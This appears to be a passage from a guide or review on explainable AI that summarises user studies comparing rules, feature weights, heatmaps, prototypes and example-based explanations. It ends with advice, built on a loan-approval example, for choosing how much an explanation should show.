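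Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, and saw the actual output after each answer. They could see the explanation for some cases and had to remember it for the rest. For another 40 cases, they had to change one feature to reverse the network's prediction, without feedback. The researchers balanced the two classes and chose cases on which each explanation matched the network 90% of the time. On the prediction task, guessing would score 50%, and applying either explanation perfectly would score 90%.

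| Task | Rules | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms: predicting with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predicting from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: reversing the prediction | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People did better with rules on mushrooms and with weights on wine. When the tree was hidden, accuracy in the rules group fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. Rules may therefore work well for people who can keep the explanation in view, but weights may be better for people who have to remember it. Neither the size of the tree nor the number of weights had a significant effect, but the range was narrow, with at most three levels of questions or six weights.

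Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done from feedback alone. After watching a network classify dozens of wines, anyone might notice that it usually puts wines with more alcohol in one class. Part of the 72.3% could come from this kind of learning.

Misplaced thresholds in the tree, as well as poor understanding, lower people's scores for reversing predictions. A tree can match a network on 90% of cases and still put its thresholds in the wrong place. Suppose the tree splits wines at 11% alcohol but the network's output changes at 11.8%. Someone who understands the tree perfectly and raises the alcohol to 11.1% will fail, while someone who carelessly raises it to 13% will succeed. People given rules made smaller changes, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found in simulations that going further past the boundary raised the success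 rate. People given weights may therefore have done better on this task partly because they made larger changes. An overall fidelity of 90% is also not enough for explanations that people will use to change an outcome.

### How people read trees and weights

To find out how people use these explanations, the researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud, and identified seven strategies, three for predicting the output and four for reversing it.

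Some students with weights multiplied each feature's value by its weight, ignored the small products and estimated whether the total was positive. Others judged by feel, remembering only which way each feature pushed the prediction and roughly how strongly. Students with a tree followed its branches from the top.

Some students with weights calculated how to reverse a prediction. One needed to remove 290 from a mushroom's total, saw that each unit of height contributed 90, and worked out that the height had to fall by a little over three units. Others relied on intuition. Students with a tree moved one feature past a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the branch. With either explanation, some students repeated what they had done in an earlier trial.

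Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer simulation of a reader, called CoXAM. Its memory uses a standard formula from psychology, in which each stored fact has an activation:

activation = ln( Σ Δt^(−0.5) ) − mismatches + noise

Each Δt is the number of seconds since one occasion when the simulated reader used the fact, and the sum covers all such occasions. "Mismatches" is the number of ways in which the fact differs from what the reader is trying to recall. Recall fails if the activation is below a threshold. Without mismatches or noise, a fact used 4 and 25 seconds ago has an activation of −0.36, which falls to −1.55 after another 75 seconds.

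CoXAM helps explain why trees are hard to remember. It stores each weight as one fact, but each question in a tree as several: the feature, the threshold and where each branch leads. To follow three questions to an answer, the reader has to recall about ten facts in sequence. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 35% of the time. Forgetting a weight removes only one term from a sum, and the sign of the total may stay the same.

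CoXAM chooses its strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × seconds needed

Here γ is how much accuracy that reader would give up to save a second. Judging wines by feel took CoXAM 11.1 seconds on average, and following the tree took 9.1. If γ is 0.01, the tree is the better choice unless judging by feel is more than two percentage points more accurate. When both explanations were available, CoXAM chose the tree for wine, although judging by feel was slightly more accurate.

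The best way to use the weights also depended on the data. For wine, CoXAM was right 73.3% of the time with judgment by feel but only 48.1% with arithmetic, because the numbers were large. For mushrooms, where the sums were easier, arithmetic did better (62.7% against 52.8%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest teaching people the better strategy before they see the explanations. This seems worth trying, since it takes little effort and leaves the explanation unchanged.

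CoXAM's average accuracy for predicting outputs was usually within about two percentage points of people's. However, the researchers had tuned it to each participant's answers, so this result doesn't show how well it would predict new people's answers. For rules on mushrooms, the much simpler account that people follow the tree and occasionally make mistakes fitted nearly as well. The researchers also inferred the 340 participants' strategies from the simulation, because only the 24 students described what they were doing.

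The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed the questions checking whether they had understood the tutorial. Almost half of those who took the check are missing from the results. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people reason with an explanation they understand, but the scores provide little evidence of how ordinary bank customers would cope. It could also distort the comparison, because if the questions about one kind of explanation were harder, the people left in that group would be more able on average.

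### Picking out the features a model used

*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each as text and as a chart. In the experiment, 280 participants judged four people's risk of either obesity or rearrest. They gave their own estimate, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, ticked the features they thought the AI had used, and could then revise their estimate. A control group saw no explanation.

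Rules did best. In the obesity task, a median of about 90% of the features people ticked were in the rule. The median was above 50% with attributions and about 30% with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group. People who saw rules also rated their understanding higher during the obesity task, but a questionnaire at the end found no difference between the groups. No kind of explanation made people trust the AI more or follow its predictions more often.

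Short explanations are at a disadvantage on this measure, because a randomly ticked feature is less likely to be on a short list. In Delaunay's sample explanations, the attribution names five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. This may partly explain why counterfactuals did poorly, but it can't explain why rules beat attributions, since the rule's list was also shorter than the attribution's in that example.

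Ticking the right features is a modest achievement, because people only had to report what the explanation contained. Many also ticked other features, and Delaunay suggests that they did so because they distrusted the explanation or expected the AI to be more complicated. In the insulin experiment, rules also helped people name the decisive factor, but did not help them predict the program's advice. Delaunay did not test prediction.

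The format also mattered, but only for obesity. With rules and attributions, people found more of the named features in text than in a chart, but with counterfactuals the chart worked better. People were also more confident in their final estimates when they saw charts. An experiment that shows rules as text and attributions as bar charts, as most software does, may therefore measure a difference in format as well as in content.

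### Heatmaps and prototypes on photographs of birds

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, or heatmap. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of heatmap with two kinds of prototype in 19 studies of 50 people each, or 950 in total.

GradCAM computes a heatmap for an ordinary image network after training. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap shows exactly what it uses to choose a class. The prototype methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Kim and colleagues simplified both. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points, but participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

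In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people would have to use the explanations. The last column of the table covers photographs that the network classified correctly, for which guessing would score 25%.

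| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chose the correct one of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed, on average, about 60% of the wrong predictions. They did better when choosing among four explanations, but when the network was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Across all such tasks, including some with everyday objects, they were right only about 40% of the time.

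The results favour neither heatmaps nor prototypes. The gap between the first two columns measures how well people told correct predictions from wrong ones. It averages 11.6 percentage points for the two heatmap methods and 11.4 for the two prototype methods, while methods of the same kind differ by much more. GradCAM did worse than BagNet on this measure but much better in the choice among four. People took longer in the prototype studies, 10 to 14 minutes compared with about 7 for heatmaps.

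BagNet shows that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. It always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so people could identify its prediction by picking the reddest of four heatmaps. They picked that one 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the heatmaps for the leading classes looked too similar.

The problem with ProtoTree was probably the prototypes, because participants could mostly follow a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of practice questions about one correctly. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). This agrees with the photographs in which ProtoPNet matched a bird's head to its stomach.

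People still wanted explanations. They would switch to a network without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. That seems like too much accuracy to give up, given how little the explanations had helped them spot errors.

### Objections to the design

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, but they had no group that saw predictions without explanations. They left it out because the species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Still, that group would have shown how often people believe an AI by default. Without it, we can't tell whether the explanations increased people's trust, reduced it or had no effect.

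The methods also explained different networks, so a difference in results between GradCAM and ProtoPNet could come from the networks. Most of the questions were about the correct species, not the network's behaviour. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may not look wrong, particularly to someone who can't tell sparrow species apart.

Davoodi and colleagues object to how the study treated prototypes. It covered only two prototype methods on one set of photographs, and it relied on fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently. It also showed prototypes in misleading rectangles, sorted them by species and hid the similarity scores, although ProtoPNet uses these scores to choose a class.

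In their version, Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten prototypes that matched a picture most strongly, each with a relative score and its class number. People then guessed which class the network had chosen.

| Method | Network's choice guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

These results are far better than HIVE's, but the task was easier because participants could add up the scores for each class number without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every picture for which ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's choice. For ProtoPool on the bird photographs, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of the network's choices.

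The two studies had consistent results when people had to look at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues asked people whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. People accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43.0% of those from TesNet, which did best. Readers can therefore follow how a prototype network adds up similarities, but they often don't see those similarities in the pictures.

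### When similar cases expose the AI's mistakes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used whole cases as examples instead of patches. Its 26 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a short biography described. They first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases with an AI's prediction, half with LIME's scores and half with the two most similar training cases. Each similar case came with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

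With LIME, people were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on biographies, not significantly better than the 61.1% and 60.0% they scored alone. With examples, they scored 71.1% and 71.2%. This improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = .04) but not quite for incomes (p = .07). Both scores with examples were also higher than the AI's 62.5%.

The researchers' counts show where the difference arose. This table combines the two tasks.

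| First answer | AI's prediction | Right in the end, with LIME | Right in the end, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 94% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | Right | 71% | 62% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 25% |

Examples helped most when the AI was wrong. In 23 of the 78 decisions where it was wrong, the AI had also been wrong on both of the similar cases, and people gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times, or 25%, close to the 21% they achieved with LIME. So nearly all the advantage of examples over LIME came from cases where the true answers showed that the AI had been wrong about similar people. When the AI was right, it had never been wrong on both examples, so this signal misled no one.

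People used this information much as they would use a track record. An explanation that showed similar cases without their true answers would not contain it. Just warning people that the AI had been wrong on the two most similar cases, without showing them the examples, might work almost as well, but the experiment did not test this.

The participants' comments suggest other reasons. LIME's highlighting on the biographies led some to scan the coloured words instead of reading the text, and one complained that it made them "think less". With examples, people could read the biography first and form their own view. Some also learned from the examples. One person noticed that the biography and an example mentioned the same organisation, realised that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

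These results are tentative because the study had only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. They also did not show anyone the AI's prediction without an explanation, so people may have followed wrong predictions just because an AI made them, and not because LIME made them more convincing.

### The same comparison without the true answers

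Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, included the missing control group. They asked 274 people to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The control group saw only the suggestion. The other three groups also saw either a SHAP heatmap, two similar training photographs, or the similar photographs with heatmaps on them. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

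The examples had no labels, because the researchers wanted all the explanations to contain about the same information.

The table separates good reliance on the AI from bad. "Accepted good advice" is how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. "Resisted bad advice" is how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted good advice | Resisted bad advice |
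| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The two groups that saw examples accepted good advice significantly more often than the heatmap group, but they resisted bad advice significantly less often than people who saw no explanation. Examples made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with examples and by 7.2 with no explanation.

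This is the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found for wrong predictions, and the missing labels are a likely reason. Casolin and colleagues chose the similar photographs using the network's internal numbers, so both usually showed the species that the AI had suggested. Such photographs tend to make the suggestion look right even when it is wrong. People had little reason to doubt it without seeing the true answers for those photographs or the AI's record on them. The tasks and participants also differed, so settling the question would require an experiment that shows the same examples with and without labels.

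In a second part of the experiment, people had to predict the AI's suggestion for four new photographs using only its explanation. When the suggestion was wrong but both examples showed the suggested species, people given examples did 33.6 percentage points better than people given heatmaps. This is unsurprising, because two pictures of the suggested species nearly give the answer away. When the suggestion was right but only one of the two examples matched it, people given examples did 29.1 points worse than people given heatmaps. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have worked out what the AI suggested without learning why. The experiment also used only one photograph for each combination of conditions.

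People who saw both heatmaps and examples resisted bad advice least often and had the lowest final accuracy, although the differences from examples alone were not significant. Casolin and colleagues think the extra pictures may have overloaded people, because the pictures mostly repeated the same information in another form.

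## Deciding how much an explanation should show

Showing people both heatmaps and similar photographs may have overloaded them, but showing less can leave out useful information. Ana's rule is short because it omits the guarantor route to approval. Anyone who writes an explanation has to decide how much to leave out to make it easier to understand, and can test that decision on readers.

### Leaving things out or making them simpler

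The lender's whole policy is to approve applicants who have a steady income and either low debt or a guarantor, and to decline everyone else. An explanation can shorten this policy by leaving part of it out and keeping the rest true, as Ana's rule does, or by replacing it with something simpler that is partly false.

| Explanation | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole policy | 100% | 100% |
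| "If income is steady and debt is low, the model approves" | 100% | 25% |
| "If income is steady, the model approves" | 75% | 50% |

Suppose a reader takes either short rule as the whole policy and expects the model to decline everyone else. The reader is right about seven of the eight possible applicants with either rule, but the mistakes have different causes. With Ana's rule, the reader is wrong about the applicant with high debt and a guarantor because they assumed the model declines everyone the rule doesn't cover. A note that the rule doesn't cover everyone might prevent this. With the simpler rule, the reader is wrong about Carla because the rule is false for her. A note that the rule has exceptions wouldn't help her much, since she couldn't tell that she was one.

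*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness from its completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it tells "the whole truth". For a rule, precision measures soundness, and coverage roughly indicates completeness.

### Varying soundness and completeness separately

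Kulesza and colleagues built a program that recommended music to 17 people, none of whom had a background in computer science. For each participant, the program found the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes and took a list of artists from them. To choose songs by those artists, 100 decision trees voted using features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the program had recommended it.

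The researchers varied soundness by explaining the choice of song with some of the real trees, with one tree trained to imitate all 100, or with a tree containing a single question. They varied completeness by showing five, ten or all 15 of the similar listeners. The more complete versions also gave the program's certainty, and the most complete ones included a flow chart of the whole process. Each participant's score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, rescaled from 0 to 10.

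| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trust in the explanations |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Best balance of benefit and effort, but least trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom | Much poorer balance of benefit and effort |
| High | Low | Among the worst | High effort for little benefit |

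Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers whose users won't read a full explanation should reduce soundness first.

Groups of four or five people are weak evidence for that conclusion. The scoring also favoured people who had more facts to repeat. The "high soundness" sheet was very incomplete, showing only four of the 100 trees, so people who saw little else may have done badly because they had only fragments to work with.

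The advice also suits music recommendations better than loan decisions. A wrong reason for recommending a song does little harm, but a lender that gives Carla a false reason may break the law and lead her to fix the wrong thing. Even with music, some people noticed when an explanation was too simple. One participant couldn't understand why the one-question tree kept returning to loudness. For decisions with serious consequences, it seems better to leave things out and say so.

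Readers are not good at judging whether an explanation is unsound or incomplete. People who saw unsound but complete explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete. Asking readers whether anything is missing therefore can't replace checking the explanation against the model.

### What to cut from a rule, a set of cases or a list of scores

Dropping a condition from a rule widens it but may introduce exceptions, while adding one can remove exceptions but usually makes the rule apply to fewer people. A set of rules that describes a whole model can also include more or fewer rules or variables. The benefit of adding more tends to shrink quickly. For the rules recovered from language models, the first few variables brought most of the fidelity.

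With examples, the author chooses how many cases to show and how different they should be. Someone who sees Ana, Ben and Carla, and always copies the decision of the most similar case, gets only four of the eight applicants right and has to guess on two. Suppose the reader instead sees Ben, who has everything in his favour, and a declined applicant who has neither a steady income, nor low debt, nor a guarantor. The same strategy now gives seven right answers from just two cases. But these two differ in every feature, so Ana couldn't learn from them what would cost her the loan. Widely spread cases are better for predicting many decisions, and close ones are better for understanding a single decision. (If the stored cases vote on the prediction, as in a wrapper box, hiding some of them also hides part of the reason for it.)

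For a feature attribution, the designer usually has to choose how many scores to show. Suppose one feature has a score of 0.2 and twenty others have 0.03 each. A chart of only the top feature makes that feature look decisive, although the hidden features add up to 0.6. A final bar for "all other features" would correct this impression and take up little space.

Hiding small scores and fitting a new linear model with fewer features can produce similar charts, but hiding scores only omits information, while refitting can also change the remaining scores. If income and debt are correlated, a new fit without debt may attribute some of debt's effect to income.

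### What slows readers down

The layout of an explanation matters as well as its length. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems using decision tables, decision trees or one of two kinds of rule. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each, like the table of the eight loan applicants. People were fastest, most accurate and most confident with decision tables, and found them easiest to use.

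According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim's summary of the same experiment in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (2019), people were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger representations, although the effect was weaker in parts of the experiment. Total size may matter less than how much of the representation the reader has to use. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues found that the most important property of a decision tree was how far down people had to read to answer a question.

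Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested the effects of several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether a change to the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took with each increase in complexity.

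| Addition to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most. The effect of repetition could have been due to chance, and the effects of extra lines and terms passed the researchers' strict significance test only for medicines.

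People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining it once and then using its name. For the loan model, this suggests writing "steady income and either low debt or a guarantor" instead of first defining a "secured applicant" as someone with low debt or a guarantor. The result may not hold for terms readers already know, or for definitions used many times in a long document. In the experiment, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition.

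None of these additions clearly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty probably appeared as extra time. Readers in a hurry might make more mistakes instead. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about the effect of a change than to make predictions, and they got more of those questions wrong. An explanation short enough for predicting a decision may therefore be too long for working out how to change it.

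### Why people may prefer a longer explanation

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer short rules, as one might expect if length slows people down. Their experiments involved 390 people and almost 3,000 judgments. In the first experiment, people compared a short rule with a longer one that covered a similar number of cases, and chose the one they found more plausible. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings.

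People did not generally prefer shorter rules. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and cities (0.20), while length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

Some participants may have misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that both groups came, not just people who were both. Someone who read "steady income and low debt" this way would think the rule covered six of the eight possible applicants instead of two. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to answer questions testing whether they understood "and" correctly. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

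Detail can make a statement more convincing while making it less likely to be true. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of people thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule sound more convincing even though it can never increase the number of cases the rule covers.

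People aren't always wrong to prefer more reasons. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that several arguments may make a stronger case than one. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe doctors who rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a list of weights for every feature. In another study they cite, students found larger models more comprehensible than smaller ones when they probably knew something about the subject, and the reverse when they did not.

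In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues looked for the point at which extra complexity stops helping. In early 2024, they asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit model's predictions. The explanations named one, two or three features. Some listed the reasons for a prediction, and others described a change that would reverse it. The most complicated combined a change that would not alter the prediction with other changes.

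People thought about 35% of explanations had enough detail with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three. Understandability ratings peaked at two features and fell slightly at three. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is best overall.

However, two features shouldn't become a general limit. The experiment tested at most three, and plain lists of reasons were still becoming more understandable at three. The published percentages also conflict. More than 80% of people reportedly found explanations with two or three features understandable, but the best combinations of explanation type and number of features reached only about 75%.

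Participants in both studies judged the explanations without having to use them. It is easy to accept a long list of reasons, but applying it to a new case means remembering every condition and combining them correctly. Even ratings of ease of use can be misleading. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, those ratings mostly followed speed, which may have mattered to participants because finishing sooner meant earning more per hour. Ratings can therefore help predict whether people will tolerate an explanation, but choosing its length requires testing how well they can use it.

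### What readers add to an explanation

Readers also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people and two models that predicted disease risk. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the presentation.

Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, and a counterfactual. For each, they judged one statement that the explanation confirmed or contradicted, and another that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.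 The right answer to "increasing both would raise the predicted risk" was therefore "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time. People most often read too much into the two explanations they understood best. People who recognised that an explanation left a question open were less confident in their answers than people who wrongly thought it gave the answer. This difference was significant for the importance chart and the model itself.

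Some of these mistakes may have been reasonable guesses. Most people know that a higher body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned the same. But a reader who relies on common sense will be wrong when a model has learned something strange, which is often what an explanation is meant to reveal.

Gaps are easy to miss when the rest of the explanation makes sense. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people judge a causal explanation complete if they can form a single mental model of it, and incomplete if they have to consider several. If the same is true of rules, "steady income and low debt" would seem complete to Ana, because nothing in it would make her think of guarantors.

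More information doesn't always prevent the problem. Every participant in the music experiment had a complete list of the features the program could use, but at some point each assumed it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

### Ways to prevent misreading

One remedy is to state how many cases a rule covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested something close to this with film ratings. One rule, which predicted that English-language films were bad, covered 995 films and was correct for 52% of them. A longer rule added the condition "released in 2010", covered only 55 films and was correct for 53%. When people saw both figures, they tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions, but the number of films covered had no clear effect.

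Readers may therefore ignore a bare coverage figure. However, participants in the experiment judged which rule was more plausible, not which cases a rule applied to. A sentence such as "the model also approves some people who don't meet these conditions" might work better, but it needs testing. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing limitations is enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list and readers may not know how to apply the warnings.

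Another remedy is to show the full set of rules and highlight the part that applies to the reader. Ana would see both routes to approval, with low debt highlighted as hers. She could read only her part but would still see that a guarantor can make up for high debt. The evidence is indirect. Lage and colleagues coloured the conditions blue and the outcomes orange because this had made rules easier to read in their pilot studies. Another study found that people are slowed mainly by the part of a tree they have to read, which suggests that a highlighted path would help. Neither study compared a highlighted set of rules with a single rule.

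A third option is to start with a short explanation and provide more detail on request. Kulesza and colleagues suggest this because their participants seldom used the flow chart, although half of those who did described the program's process correctly. People who chose to read it may have been more interested to begin with. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved people's measured understanding. The people who most need the detail may not ask for it, because they don't know that anything is missing, so the short explanation should include anything that could prevent a serious mistake.

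Xuan and colleagues prefer to combine complementary explanations, such as a counterfactual and an importance chart, but they did not test this. The combination of heatmaps and photographs gives some reason for caution, although the two mostly repeated the same information. There is better evidence for showing several counterfactuals, which Bove and colleagues found improved both understanding and satisfaction.

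### Choosing the kind and length

The right length depends on what the reader has to do, so that is the place to start.

| Reader's task | What to try first | What to include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict decisions on new cases | Rules that stay in view | What happens when no rule applies |
| Change a decision | Contrastive examples or rules | Every realistic route to the other outcome |
| Catch the model's mistakes | Similar cases | The true outcome of each case |
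| See which inputs counted | Feature attribution | The direction of each score and the total of those not shown |
| Find a fault in the training data | Influential training cases | Why the method chose them |

1. Write down the questions that the reader will need to answer. Carla's is "What would get me approved?", while a loan officer's is "What will the model decide about the next applicant?"

2. Choose a kind of explanation from the table and check its faithfulness with the test for that kind.

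3. Write the shortest version that answers the questions. For Carla, this could be "Lower your debt or find a guarantor. Either is enough if your income stays steady." The loan officer needs the whole policy. Leave out true details before adding false simplifications. If a simplification is unavoidable, measure how often it is wrong, especially in cases where a mistake would be costly.

4. List the wrong conclusions that a reader might draw, and add a sentence to prevent the most harmful one. If Ana's rule is all that applicants see, that sentence should mention guarantors.

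5. Test this version against a shorter and a longer one, using different readers for each. Include questions that the explanation answers and some that it leaves open, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Record time as well as accuracy, and decide in advance how much accuracy an extra second is worth. If it is worth one percentage point, then by the timings of Lage and colleagues an extra line has to raise accuracy by about one point, and a new concept by about six.

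6. Make the remaining detail available on request, and record how often people open it. If they rarely do, and keep getting questions wrong that it would have answered, move that detail into the main explanation.
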